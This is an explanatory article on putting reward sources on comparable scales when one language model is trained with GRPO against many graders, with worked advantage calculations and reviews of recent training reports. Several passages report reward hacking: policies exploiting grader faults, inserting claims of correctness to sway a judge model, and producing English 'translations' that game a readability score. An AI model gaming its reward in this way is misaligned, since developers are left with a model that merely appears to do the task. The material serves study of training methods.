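# Putting different reward sources on comparable scales in multi-domain reinforcement learning

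## Training one language model against many graders

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a grader gives it a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers. In multi-domain reinforcement learning, they train one model on several broad families of tasks in a single run, such as mathematics, programming, instruction following and general writing.

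Each family of tasks needs its own grader, meaning anything that scores a response. A short program can compare a mathematical answer with a reference, and generated code can be run against tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment. A letter or a story has no reference answer, so developers score it with a reward model, a second neural network trained on human preferences, or with a checklist of criteria. Some graders return 0 or 1, others return a fraction, and others return any number, positive or negative. Training uses all of these scores to adjust the same model parameters, so differences in scale between graders can change what the model learns.

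### The policy-gradient update

The language model under training is the policy, π. It receives a prompt x and samples a complete response y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole response, π(y | x), is the product of the token probabilities. A grader then assigns the response a reward, r(x, y), and training aims to raise the average reward of the policy's own responses.

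Nobody can differentiate a test suite, so the procedure needs a way to improve the average without a slope from the grader. The policy gradient supplies one by differentiating the policy's probabilities and treating the reward as a plain multiplier. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, derive it from the identity ∇π = π ∇ log π, where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. If J is the average reward and E an average over sampled prompts and responses, then

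∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

In practice, the trainer samples responses, scores them, and moves the parameters in the direction that raises each response's log-probability, weighted by its reward.

Weighting policy updates by raw rewards makes them noisy. Suppose a reward model gives three responses the scores 7, 8 and 9. The updates then push up the probability of all three, including the worst, and the preference for the best one emerges only over many samples. Subtracting a well-chosen baseline reduces this noise. With a baseline of 8, the scores become −1, 0 and +1, so the updates push the worst response down and the best one up. Wang and colleagues show that a baseline which depends on the prompt but not on the sampled response leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Because probabilities always sum to one, the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own responses is zero, and multiplying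 it by a constant still gives zero.

The advantage, A, measures how much better a response scored than the baseline. With it the update becomes

∇J = E[ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The update raises the response's log-probability if the advantage A is positive and lowers it if A is negative, more strongly when A is larger in magnitude. The grader influences the parameters in this update only through A, so the scale of a reward matters only through its effect on A.

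### The GRPO advantage

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the usual algorithm for training on human preferences, uses a learned value function as its baseline. This function is a network that predicts the remaining reward from each point in a response. PPO trains it alongside the policy and computes the advantage from the difference between predicted and actual rewards.

The value network is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to make predictions at every token although the score usually arrives only at the last one. For these reasons DeepSeek's researchers dropped it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy samples a group of G responses to the same prompt, a grader scores each of them, and the group supplies its own baseline:

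A = (r − group mean) / group spread

The spread is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Every token of a response receives the same advantage. The full GRPO objective also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference model, but neither changes how rewards are converted into advantages.

Take four responses to one mathematics problem, with scores 1, 1, 0 and 0. The group mean is 0.5. Each score lies 0.5 from the mean, so the average squared deviation is 0.25 and the spread is 0.5. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the update raises the log-probability of the two correct responses as strongly as it lowers that of the two wrong ones. (Wang and colleagues divide by G when they compute the standard deviation, as here. Some implementations divide by G − 1, which would give ±0.87.)

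If only one of the four responses had been correct, its advantage would be about +1.73 and that of each of the others about −0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all four had been correct, or all four wrong, every numerator would be zero. Any group whose scores are all equal (a zero-variance group) therefore gives no policy-gradient signal.

Adding a constant to all the rewards in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves these advantages unchanged. Scores of 100, 100, 0 and 0 again give +1, +1, −1 and −1. So do scores of 0.71, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.70, which can be a problem because a gap of 0.01 may be just noise in the grader. Variants of the formula that use a different divisor, or statistics from the whole batch, handle scale differently.

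### Why developers train on several domains at once

Some skills hardly improve unless the model practises them directly. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) took 3,000 training examples from each of six domains and trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on each domain alone and on the 18,000-example mixture. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved readily even when the training examples came from another domain. Performance on logic puzzles, table questions and simulation (working out what a program does without running it) improved meaningfully only with training examples from the same domain, so a developer who wants a general model cannot rely on training in mathematics alone. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that this is probably because models see far less of this material in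 pretraining.

Developers can train a model on the domains in sequence, train it on them together, or train separate specialists and merge them later. NVIDIA trained its earlier Nemotron models in separate stages and switched to joint training for the third generation. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that joint training was more stable and less prone to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting faults in the grader, and that staged training often degraded some capabilities. Its evidence is a set of benchmark curves that rise steadily through one joint run. The curves show that joint training works, but they include no staged run for comparison.

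The joint stage now covers many domains. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) it includes terminal use, mathematics, code, chat, safety and long-document questions, with 16 responses per prompt and a global batch size of 8,192. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), however, NVIDIA put end-to-end software engineering in a later stage, because those responses take much longer to generate and would have delayed the rest, and trained on human preferences in a stage after that.

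*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) directly compares mixing and merging, using a 4-billion-parameter model and five domains: mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and agent tasks. The mixed model trained on all five together. The merged model was distilled from five specialists, learning to match the relevant one on each kind of prompt. Across nine benchmarks the mixed model averaged 61.2 and the merged one 61.6, and the mixed run used 58.3% as many GPU hours. Interference between domains was small, and training on one reasoning domain helped with the others. All the rewards were verifiable, so the results offer little guidance on adding a reward model with an open-ended range.

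Recent practice combines the two approaches. The pipeline in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) trains the larger model with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, then trains specialist teachers and distils them into one student. The smaller model receives only fine-tuning and the verifiable-reward stage.

### Why they use several graders

Cheng and colleagues limited every reward to 0 or 1 but still needed three ways to verify responses. They used rules to match final answers in mathematics, logic, simulation and table questions. Code had to pass a suite of tests. For science, where a correct answer can be worded in many ways, they used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to judge whether a response agreed with the reference.

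Most projects mix reward formats. In *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, while an instruction-following response earns the proportion of its constraints that it satisfies. A program that passes three out of four tests therefore scores 0, while a summary that meets three out of four constraints scores 0.75. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) combines exact matching, sandboxed code and learned yes-or-no judges with a preference model for search tasks. Only the differences between the preference model's scores are meaningful, so its zero point is arbitrary.

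Exact checks also cover only a narrow subset of the tasks on which developers want models to improve, as *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) observes. It therefore uses checklists that a language model marks item by item.

Scoring every domain with one reward model would avoid the mismatch in scales. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tried this by replacing half of the mathematics prompts in a run with chat prompts and scoring both halves with the same reward model. The policy kept its gains in mathematics and added most of the available gains on open-ended benchmarks. The paper also tested using a verifier for the half with checkable answers and the reward model for the chat half. With questions drawn from the web, this did worse on the open-ended benchmarks than using the reward model for both. Mismatched scales could explain the result, but changing the grader also changes which responses score highest,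 and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The case against a single grader is therefore weaker for mathematics and chat than common practice suggests. It remains strong for code, because running a program establishes facts about its behavior that a reward model can only estimate from the text.

### Rewards on one response, graders across a batch

Different rewards can meet at two points in training, and scale matters at both.

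They can meet on a single response. A developer who wants answers that are correct, well formatted and short scores each response for all three and adds up the results. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) describes training on several rewards in this way as routine. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, write out the usual recipe, which sums the n rewards of a response,

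r_sum = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

and then puts r_sum through the GRPO formula as if it were one reward. In their tool-calling experiment, in which a model learns to call external software, a format reward takes the value 0 or 1 and a correctness reward runs from −3 to 3. The scales collide in the addition. A point of format counts for exactly as much as a point of correctness, and correctness has six points to move through where format has one. Dividing the total by its spread afterwards rescales everything together and leaves the proportions inside the total as they were.

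Reward scales also matter when each prompt has its own grader and prompts from many tasks share one update. The trainer adds gradients across tasks, not scores, and multiplies each gradient by its own advantage, so a task with larger advantages takes a larger share of the update. If the trainer subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the spread, a mathematics group with scores 1, 1, 0 and 0 has advantages of ±0.5, while a writing group with reward-model scores of 4, 4, −4 and −4 has advantages of ±4, eight times as large. Dividing each group by its own spread brings both to ±1. The two tasks may still have unequal influence, since one may produce more zero-variance groups than the other, or larger gradients for the same advantage.

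Large training runs often contain both situations. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, trained LongCat-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, on four tasks in one run, each with its own set of rewards:

| Task | Rewards combined on each response |
|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | Correct answer; length |
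| Code generation | Working code; length |
| Instruction following | Rule-checked constraints; checklist |
| General writing | Length; reward model; checklist |

Rewards in the same row are combined for each response, while different rows are combined in the batch. Suppose the trainer adds the rewards in each row and applies the GRPO formula to the sum. Multiplying the reward model's scores by ten before adding them would leave length and the checklist with little influence on writing prompts. The weight of writing relative to mathematics would hardly change, because dividing by the group spread would bring the writing advantages back to their usual size. Without that division, the larger scores would also make writing prompts outweigh mathematics in the shared update.

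## What each kind of grader returns

GRPO compares the scores of responses to the same prompt, so a grader's stated range is a poor guide to its effect on training. An answer check and a checklist can both score from 0 to 1, yet the answer check may give some responses in a group 0 and the rest 1, while the checklist gives them all between 0.8 and 1. The advantages depend on how scores are distributed within a group, how often they tie, and what errors the grader usually makes.

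### Rule-based answer checks

An answer check extracts the final answer from a response, usually from a place that the prompt specifies. It then removes differences in notation and compares the answer with a reference answer. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Vero* (Sarch, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used four such checks to train vision-language models: exact string matching, matching of multiple-choice letters, symbolic parsing of numbers, and matching against a list of accepted synonyms.

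If a share p of the responses in a group is correct, the group mean is p and the spread is √(p(1 − p)). The spread reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half the responses are correct. If each response has an independent probability p of being correct, the chance of a zero-variance group of size G is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight responses per prompt, this chance is below 1% at p = 0.5, but 43% at p = 0.9 and 92% at p = 0.99. Prompts therefore stop contributing as the policy masters them. Tencent's *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025) removed prompts on which the model always succeeded or always failed, and dropped samples with zero advantage during training. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) makes overly hard prompts easier by appending the start of a worked line of reasoning, so that some responses succeed, and reveals less of it as training proceeds.

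Most errors of rule-based checks are false negatives, where the check rejects a correct answer because it is written in an unexpected form. For example, a strict comparison rejects "sodium chloride" if the reference is "NaCl". Sarch and colleagues reduced this problem by removing units and currency symbols from the references, converting numbers to decimals, and discarding questions whose answers they could not reduce to a single form. Tencent instead trained a small classifier to recognise matching answers despite differences in spacing, units or synonyms. This changes which responses pass, but the reward is still either 0 or 1.

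The check also produces false positives, because it evaluates only the final answer. A blind guess on a four-option question earns full reward a quarter of the time. Sarch and colleagues excluded datasets of binary questions for this reason.

### Code sandboxes

A sandbox takes a program and a set of tests, runs the program on each test input and compares the output with the expected one. If the program passes m of n tests, the trainer can use either of two rewards:

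all-or-nothing: r = 1 if m = n, otherwise 0

fractional: r = m / n

All-or-nothing scoring returns one of two values, like an answer check. Fractional scores are multiples of 1/n for n tests, and they often cluster at 0 and 1 because a program that does not compile fails every test and a correct one passes them all.

Choosing between all-or-nothing and fractional scoring can reverse the sign of an advantage. Suppose four programs pass 10, 9, 3 and 0 of 10 tests. All-or-nothing scoring gives 1, 0, 0 and 0, with advantages of about +1.73 for the first program and −0.58 for the rest. Fractional scoring gives 1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0, with advantages of about +1.08, +0.84, −0.60 and −1.32. Fractional scoring therefore strongly reinforces the program that fails one test, while all-or-nothing scoring discourages it. Reinforcing that program helps if it is a step towards a working one, but does harm if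 the failed test covers the only difficult case.

Fractional scores help most on hard problems, where no response passes every test and all-or-nothing scoring would give every response in the group the same score. But they also give partial credit to programs that handle only trivial inputs. Under either rule, a weak test suite lets faulty programs pass, and a mistaken test fails correct ones.

### Discriminative reward models

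A discriminative reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single unbounded number, s(x, y). Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single value. They train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked the better response.

The Bradley-Terry formula connects the scores with these choices. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers response y₁ to y₂ as

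P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂)))

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Now add any quantity c(x), which may depend on the prompt but not on the response, to every score for that prompt. The difference in the exponent becomes

(s(x, y₁) + c(x)) − (s(x, y₂) + c(x)) = s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂)

and c(x) disappears. The probabilities are the same for every choice of c(x), so the preference data cannot determine it. This is why the zero point is arbitrary, and it can differ from prompt to prompt.

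Suppose two responses to a request for a poem score 3.2 and 2.2, while two responses to a legal question score −4.0 and −5.0. For each pair, the model predicts that annotators would prefer the first response 73% of the time. These scores don't establish that the weaker poem is better than the stronger legal answer, because the training data contain no comparison between them. Pooling raw scores from different prompts mixes the arbitrary offsets c(x) with real differences in quality. Subtracting the group mean removes c(x) exactly.

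The unit of the score is less arbitrary than the zero, because the training data constrain the size of the gaps between scores. In the example, doubling every score would raise the predicted preference from 73% to 88%. The more consistently annotators' choices agree, the wider the gaps that fit the data. Two reward models trained on different data can therefore rank responses identically and still have different spreads.

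A reward model's scores are continuous and almost never tie, so a group rarely has zero variance, even when its responses are equally good and the differences in score are noise. Reward models often give higher scores for superficial features that accompany good answers in their training data, such as length, confident wording or tidy formatting. They are also less reliable on responses unlike those in their training pairs, and reinforcement learning tends to produce such responses.

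### Generative reward models

A generative reward model is a language model that receives the prompt, the response, grading instructions and sometimes a reference answer. It writes a judgement, which a program converts into a number in one of several ways.

The simplest is a verdict, such as "yes" or "no", which becomes 1 or 0. Like an answer check, it takes only two values, but it is wrong more often. *Soft-SVeRL* measured the error rate on instructions whose constraints a program could also check. When asked whether a response satisfied the whole instruction, GPT-OSS-20B accepted 47.7% of responses that met every constraint and 33.8% of those that missed at least one. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 55.2% and 29.1%. Some of these disagreements reflect a stricter reading of the instruction. For example, the model might reject *1984* in a list of science fiction books because critics often classify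 it as political fiction, while the program only counts the items.

In a second method, a judge model scores each response from 1 to 10. Sarch and colleagues use a 32-billion-parameter judge to score open-ended responses this way, then convert the score to a reward between 0 and 1. Such judges tend to use only part of the scale, so a group may contain mostly 7s and 8s. If four responses score 8, 8, 8 and 7, the GRPO advantages are +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. Three correct answers and one wrong one would get the same advantages, even though the judge might not repeat the one-point difference on a second reading.

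The third method reads the model's probabilities instead of its text. For a yes-or-no question the reward can be

r = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

where P is the probability that the model assigns to each verdict token. This breaks ties between responses with the same verdict. The same approach works for numerical scores: a judge that gives a probability of 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "8" yields an average of 7.4. Language models are often very confident after writing out their reasoning, however, so the probabilities may crowd near 0 and 1 and separate responses little better than the bare verdict.

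Some generative models compare two responses instead of grading one. Tencent trained such a model on about 200,000 human-labelled pairs and uses it to compare each response with a reference answer. For factual questions the reference is the correct answer, while for creative writing it is only a guide to the meaning. Such models often favour a response because of its position, so Tencent trained on each pair in both orders. A variant that reads written reasoning was markedly more accurate on multi-step problems but took more compute to run.

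A policy can also learn to write text that sways the judge. Sarch and colleagues found responses containing statements that the answer was complete and correct, and they rewrote the judge's instructions to give such responses the lowest score.

### Checklists

A checklist grader takes a prompt, a response and a list of yes-or-no criteria. A language model or a program marks each criterion, with v = 1 if the response meets it and v = 0 if not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

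r = (w₁v₁ + … + w_K v_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

Here K is the number of criteria and the w are their weights. Some developers set the reward to 0 if the response fails an essential criterion. For example, a rubric might require a summary to be accurate (weight 3), under 100 words (weight 1) and free of jargon (weight 1). An accurate, jargon-free summary that is too long scores 4/5. An inaccurate one that meets the other two criteria scores 2/5, or 0 if accuracy is essential.

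With K equally weighted criteria, scores are multiples of 1/K. Criteria that every response meets add the same amount to every score, which cancels when the trainer subtracts the group mean, so the standard deviation depends only on the criteria on which responses differ. If all responses to a prompt meet five of six criteria and half of them meet the sixth, the scores are 0.83 and 1 and their standard deviation is 0.083. An answer check that half the responses pass has a standard deviation of 0.5, six times as large, although both graders score from 0 to 1.

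Partial credit changes what the policy learns. *Soft-SVeRL* compares two targets: strict success, which is 1 only if a response meets every criterion, and the fraction of criteria met. The fraction distinguishes between incomplete responses that would all score 0 under strict success, but it also rewards responses that fail the instruction as a whole.

The paper argues that the fraction can still be the better training signal if the verifier makes mistakes. A single yes-or-no verdict can have a variance of up to 1/4, while the average of K verdicts has a variance of at most 1/(4K) if their errors are independent. Errors on the same response are often correlated, which reduces the gain. The fraction also has a bias equal to the credit it gives to incomplete responses, and adding more criteria does not remove this bias.

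The measured error rates show how the two effects trade off. When GPT-OSS-20B marked single constraints, it accepted 87.3% of those the response had met and 28.3% of those it had not. Consider a response that should score 0 under the strict rule, with six criteria and independent errors:

| Criteria met | Average checklist score | Mean squared error, checklist | Mean squared error, single verdict |
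|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 5 of 6 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.34 |

The checklist's score is closer to the strict target for the poor response and much further from it for the nearly successful one. Near-successes become more common as the policy improves, so the bias from partial credit may matter more late in training.

*Soft-SVeRL* provides moderate support for partial credit. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 instructions and evaluated it on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The model scored 73.9% before training. With GPT-OSS-20B as the verifier, it reached 84.2% when rewarded with checklist fractions and 80.8% when rewarded with single verdicts on the whole response. With GPT-OSS-120B, checklist fractions scored slightly lower than single verdicts, at 85.0% against 85.6%. Decomposition therefore seems to help when the verifier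 is weak. However, the checklist verifier both gives partial credit and answers narrower questions, and the comparison does not show how strict scoring of the same individual judgements would have performed.

A compromise keeps partial credit but widens the gap between partial and full success. In the self-verifying version of the method, a response earns 1 if it meets every criterion and otherwise a constant β times the fraction it meets. With β = 0.5, a response that meets five of six criteria scores 0.42 instead of 0.83.

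Poor criteria are another source of error. A checklist may omit a requirement, combine two in one question, or add one that isn't in the prompt, such as that the response be engaging. *Soft-SVeRL* tested this by keeping GPT-OSS-20B as the verifier and varying the source of the checklists. After 200 training steps, the model reached 75.1% with checklists it wrote itself before training, 82.4% with checklists from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9% with the true list of constraints. The choice of verifier also matters. When the policy marked its own responses without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps, which is consistent with a verifier that had come to approve almost everything. Approving every criterion also produces zero-variance groups.

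### Format and length rewards

Developers usually add smaller rewards for the form of a response. A format reward checks that the response has the required structure, and a length reward discourages responses that run too long. Sarch and colleagues combine both with the task's own grader:

R = 0.8 · R_task + 0.2 · R_format + R_length

The format reward is 1 if the response has a non-empty block of reasoning followed by an answer block, and 0 otherwise. For tasks with a short definite answer, the reward drops from 1 to 0.5 if the response doesn't mark exactly one final answer. The length term is 0 until the response comes within 2,048 tokens of the limit, then falls linearly to −1 at the limit.

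A correct, well-formatted response that ends exactly at the limit therefore receives 0.8 + 0.2 − 1 = 0, while a short, well-formatted but wrong response receives 0.2. The length penalty isn't scaled by a weight, so at its full size it cancels the rewards for correctness and format combined.

Within a group, the format reward tends to become constant once the model has learned the structure, and the length term is 0 for most responses and negative for a few. Even a small reward can determine the whole update if the main one is constant. Suppose eight responses are all wrong and one of them also breaks the format. The seven correctly formatted responses each total 0.2, and the other totals 0. Dividing by the group spread gives the badly formatted response an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38 each, so the update mildly reinforces seven wrong answers because their format is correct.

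The table sets out the usual properties of each grader. The shapes are tendencies and depend on the prompts and the policy.

| Grader | Range | Typical scores within a group | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 0 or 1 | Two values; all equal on very easy or very hard prompts | Rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form |
| Sandbox, all tests | 0 or 1 | Two values; often all 0 on hard problems | Passes a faulty program when tests are weak |
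| Sandbox, fraction | 0 to 1 | Steps of 1/n, with clusters at 0 and 1 | Reinforces programs that do not work |
| Discriminative reward model | Any number | Continuous, almost no ties | Favours length or style; zero point varies by prompt |
| Generative model, verdict | 0 or 1 | Two values | Misjudges responses with many requirements |
| Generative model, score | 1 to 10 | A few neighbouring integers, many ties | Turns a one-point fluctuation into a large advantage |
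| Generative model, probability | 0 to 1 | Continuous, often crowded at the ends | Reports high confidence in wrong verdicts |
| Checklist | 0 to 1 | Steps of 1/K with equal weights | Credits incomplete responses; depends on good criteria |
| Format reward | 0 to 1 | Nearly constant after early training | Determines the update when other rewards tie |
| Length penalty | −1 to 0 in *Vero* | Mostly 0, with a few negative values | Cancels the reward for a correct answer |

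### How deployed systems combine graders

Tencent's reward system for *Hunyuan-TurboS* covers 16 sub-topics with more than 30 scoring services. It uses a generative reward model for most tasks, the answer-matching classifier for mathematics and similar tasks, and a sandbox that runs code in 36 programming languages. The system can call several services for one prompt. For questions of fact, for example, it uses models that detect invented claims, with and without a reference answer, and models that assess the user's experience.

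An aggregation module applies domain-specific rules and combines the results into one score. It may combine a reward model's score with a repetition penalty, or a creative-writing model's score with a critic's. Training also uses some of the graders at different stages. The first stage covers logic, code, mathematics and science, and the second covers general tasks but takes 10% of its data from the first stage.

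*Hunyuan-TurboS* reports that raw rewards can make advantage estimates unstable, so its trainer rescales the rewards within each prompt's group. The rescaling is meant to give poor responses negative advantages and good responses positive ones. The ordinary GRPO formula cannot guarantee this. If four bad responses score 2, 2, 3 and 3 out of 10, the two that score 3 receive advantages of +1. Preventing that requires a standard from outside the group for what counts as a good response. The paper's description doesn't include such a standard or a formula for the rescaling. It also omits the fusion weights and the rule that converts test results into a sandbox score.

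Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* gives less detail. The developers merged reasoning, agent and instruction-following tasks into a multi-stage pipeline and extended what they call a unified verifier system to text, images and other media. The chapter on post-training does not list the graders or state how the trainer normalises rewards. The training objectives multiply each response's contribution by an advantage, but the chapter does not define how to compute that advantage. The objectives build on GRPO and a close relative, so division by the group spread is a reasonable guess. One technique reduces the weight of prompts on which the group's average accuracy exceeds a threshold, which implies that at least some tasks have a measure of correctness.

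The pipeline follows the one for the previous generation, ERNIE 4.5. Baidu's model card for one model in that family, *ERNIE 4.5 0.3B PT*, lists supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and a modified reinforcement learning method called Unified Preference Optimization. Direct preference optimization trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses and needs no numerical reward, so it doesn't have the same scaling problem.

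*Vero*, the most explicit of the three, routes each prompt to one of ten task rewards, all between 0 and 1. These include the four exact checks, the language-model judge, the overlap between predicted and true boxes around objects, the share of correct fields in a web action, and the share of programmatically checked constraints that a response satisfies. For each response, the trainer combines one task reward with the format and length terms, then applies the GRPO formula to the total. Different task rewards therefore appear together only in the batch.

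Sarch and colleagues tested routing by training the same 7-billion-parameter model with a standard mathematics checker for every task. The average benchmark score was 51.8, compared with 57.2 with routed rewards and 52.4 before training. Most of the loss came from captioning and instruction following, where the score fell from 64.8 to 34.3, while routed rewards raised it to 70.6. The score probably fell because a mathematics checker rejects almost every caption, which produces zero-variance groups, while the other tasks teach the model to answer tersely. Scores for charts and science differed by less than one point between the two reward methods.

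This experiment supports matching the grader to the task, but it does not isolate the effect of normalisation. A second comparison tested three training algorithms, GRPO and two of its variants, with the same rewards. It does not isolate that effect either, because the standard forms of all three divide by the spread of rewards within each group.

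## How a reward with a wide spread suppresses the others

When a trainer adds up several rewards for each response and normalises the total, the reward whose scores vary most within the group has the most influence on the advantages. A reward's influence depends on its weight multiplied by its spread, and developers choose the weight but rarely the spread.

### The effective weight of a reward

For one group of responses, let μ_k be the mean of reward k and σ_k its spread. The standardised score z_k = (r_k − μ_k) / σ_k has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, whatever the grader's units. Bai and colleagues use it to rewrite each reward as

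r_k = μ_k + σ_k z_k

and then add all n of them:

r₁ + … + r_n = (μ₁ + … + μ_n) + (σ₁z₁ + … + σ_n z_n)

The sum of the means is the same for every response in the group, so subtracting the group mean removes it. Dividing by σ_sum, the spread of the total, leaves

A = (σ₁z₁ + … + σ_n z_n) / σ_sum

The standardised scores all have the same spread, so σ_k determines how strongly reward k moves the advantage. If the developer multiplies each reward by a weight w_k before adding them, the effective weight of reward k becomes w_kσ_k.

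A correctness reward that runs from −3 to 3 therefore outweighs a 0-or-1 format reward only in groups whose responses differ enough in correctness.

Bai and colleagues measure the imbalance with the ratio

(σ₁ + … + σ_n)² / (n(σ₁² + … + σ_n²))

which equals 1 when all the spreads are equal and approaches 1/n when one of them dwarfs the rest. The ratio takes equal influence as the ideal, so a developer who wants correctness to count for more than length should not aim for 1.

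### A worked case

Suppose an answer check and a reward model both score four responses to the same prompt, and the trainer adds the two scores.

| Response | Correctness | Reward model | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | −1.53 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | +0.65 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 | +1.09 |

Correctness has a spread of 0.5. The reward model's scores have a mean of 2 and deviations of −4, −1, 2 and 3. Their squares average 7.5, which gives a spread of 2.74. The summed rewards have a mean of 2.5 and deviations of −3.5, −0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Their squares average 5.25, which gives a spread of 2.29. Dividing these deviations by 2.29 gives the advantages in the table. The update discourages both correct responses and reinforces both wrong ones.

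Correctness has a weight of 0.5 / 2.29 = 0.22 in the advantage, and the reward model has a weight of 2.74 / 2.29 = 1.20, about five and a half times as much. For response 2, correctness contributes +0.22 and the reward model −0.44, so its advantage is −0.22.

Weighting correctness four to one does not solve the problem. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the effective weights are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for correctness and 0.2 × 2.74 = 0.55 for the reward model. The totals become 0.4, 1.0, 0.8 and 1.0, with advantages of −1.63, +0.82, 0 and +0.82. Response 1 is correct and still receives the strongest discouragement, while response 4 is wrong and receives as much reinforcement as response 2. (Their tie is an example of a separate weakness of adding, which Liu and colleagues describe: different combinations of rewards can collapse to one advantage.)

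Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, express the same effect as a correlation. The correlation between reward i and the advantage is

(σ_i² + X_i) / (σ_i σ_sum)

where X_i is the sum of the covariances between reward i and each of the others. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this reduces to σ_i / σ_sum, so two rewards with spreads of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. In the four-response case, the covariance is −1.25. The reward model's correlation with the advantage is then almost exactly 1, and that of correctness is −0.87. Using only the centred sum, without dividing by its spread, gives the same correlations, because dividing by a positive constant cannot change them.

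### What happens in training

Ichihara and colleagues first tested the effect on a bandit problem, in which a policy repeatedly picks one of 50 actions and receives noisy rewards. Three rewards had the same underlying ranking of the actions, but their noise had standard deviations of about 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO on the summed rewards learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, and so did a variant that only centres the sum. Because the ranking was the same for all three rewards, the failure came from the noisiest reward having the greatest weight rather than from a conflict between objectives.

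They then trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy (BLEURT, a learned comparison with a reference translation) and one for readability. In their training curves, readability had the wider spread throughout. With Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. Some of the trained model's "translations" were in plain English, which the readability formula scored highly. The study used no human raters, but GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, preferred the trained model's output to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. With Sarashina, a Japanese model, accuracy also fell, from 0.66 to 0.62, but the judge preferred the trained model 66.0% of the time. Suppressing the accuracy reward lowered accuracy in both cases but did not always make the translations worse overall.

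Some researchers regard a wide spread as useful. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, argue that it indicates a stronger learning signal, and they deliberately weight each standardised reward by

w_kσ_k / (w₁σ₁ + … + w_nσ_n)

These weights have the same proportions as those in the raw sum. The method differs from GRPO on summed rewards only in its divisor, which is larger unless all the rewards are perfectly correlated, so it produces smaller advantages. With accuracy and length rewards on Qwen3-4B-Base, it averaged 42.2% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.0% for adding raw rewards and 38.8% for normalising each reward separately before combining them. The last two results are close, which suggests that weighting by spread made little difference in this setting and that the gain came from the smaller advantages.

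Whether a reward's spread is a good guide depends on what causes it. Jiang and colleagues kept every reward between 0 and 1, so a wide spread mostly meant that responses differed in accuracy or length. In the bandit problem, the spread came from noise. In a reward model with unbounded scores, it partly reflects the arbitrary unit of those scores.

### Graders mixed across a batch

If the trainer only centres the rewards, spread also determines the relative influence of prompts with different graders. A centred reward is r − μ = σz, so the typical size of a task's advantages equals its grader's spread. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) points out that dividing by the group spread would give every prompt the same variance.

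Consider a batch with equal numbers of mathematics, code and writing prompts, with groups like these:

| Task and grader | Scores | Spread | Share of the summed spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, answer check | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Code, fraction of tests passed | 1, 1, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.1 | 3% |
| Writing, reward model | −2, 1, 4, 5 | 2.74 | 82% |

A writing prompt therefore contributes about 27 times as much to the parameter update as a code prompt, ignoring differences in gradient size that remain after normalisation.

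The trainer multiplies the combined gradient by one learning rate, which the developer has to keep low enough for the largest gradients. This also shrinks the updates from tasks with smaller gradients. If the writing updates destabilise the run and the developer cuts the learning rate to a fifth, the mathematics and code updates also shrink to a fifth, although they were never too large.

Gradient clipping has a similar effect. To prevent extreme steps, trainers usually scale the whole gradient down to a maximum length if it exceeds that length. Suppose the three tasks' gradients have lengths equal to their spreads and are at right angles to each other. The combined length is √(0.5² + 0.1² + 2.74²) ≈ 2.79. With a limit of 1, clipping multiplies everything by 0.36, so the code gradient falls from 0.1 to 0.036. Without the writing prompts, the combined length would have been 0.51, and the trainer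 would not have clipped it. A single writing prompt with extreme scores can therefore weaken the updates for every other task in its batch.

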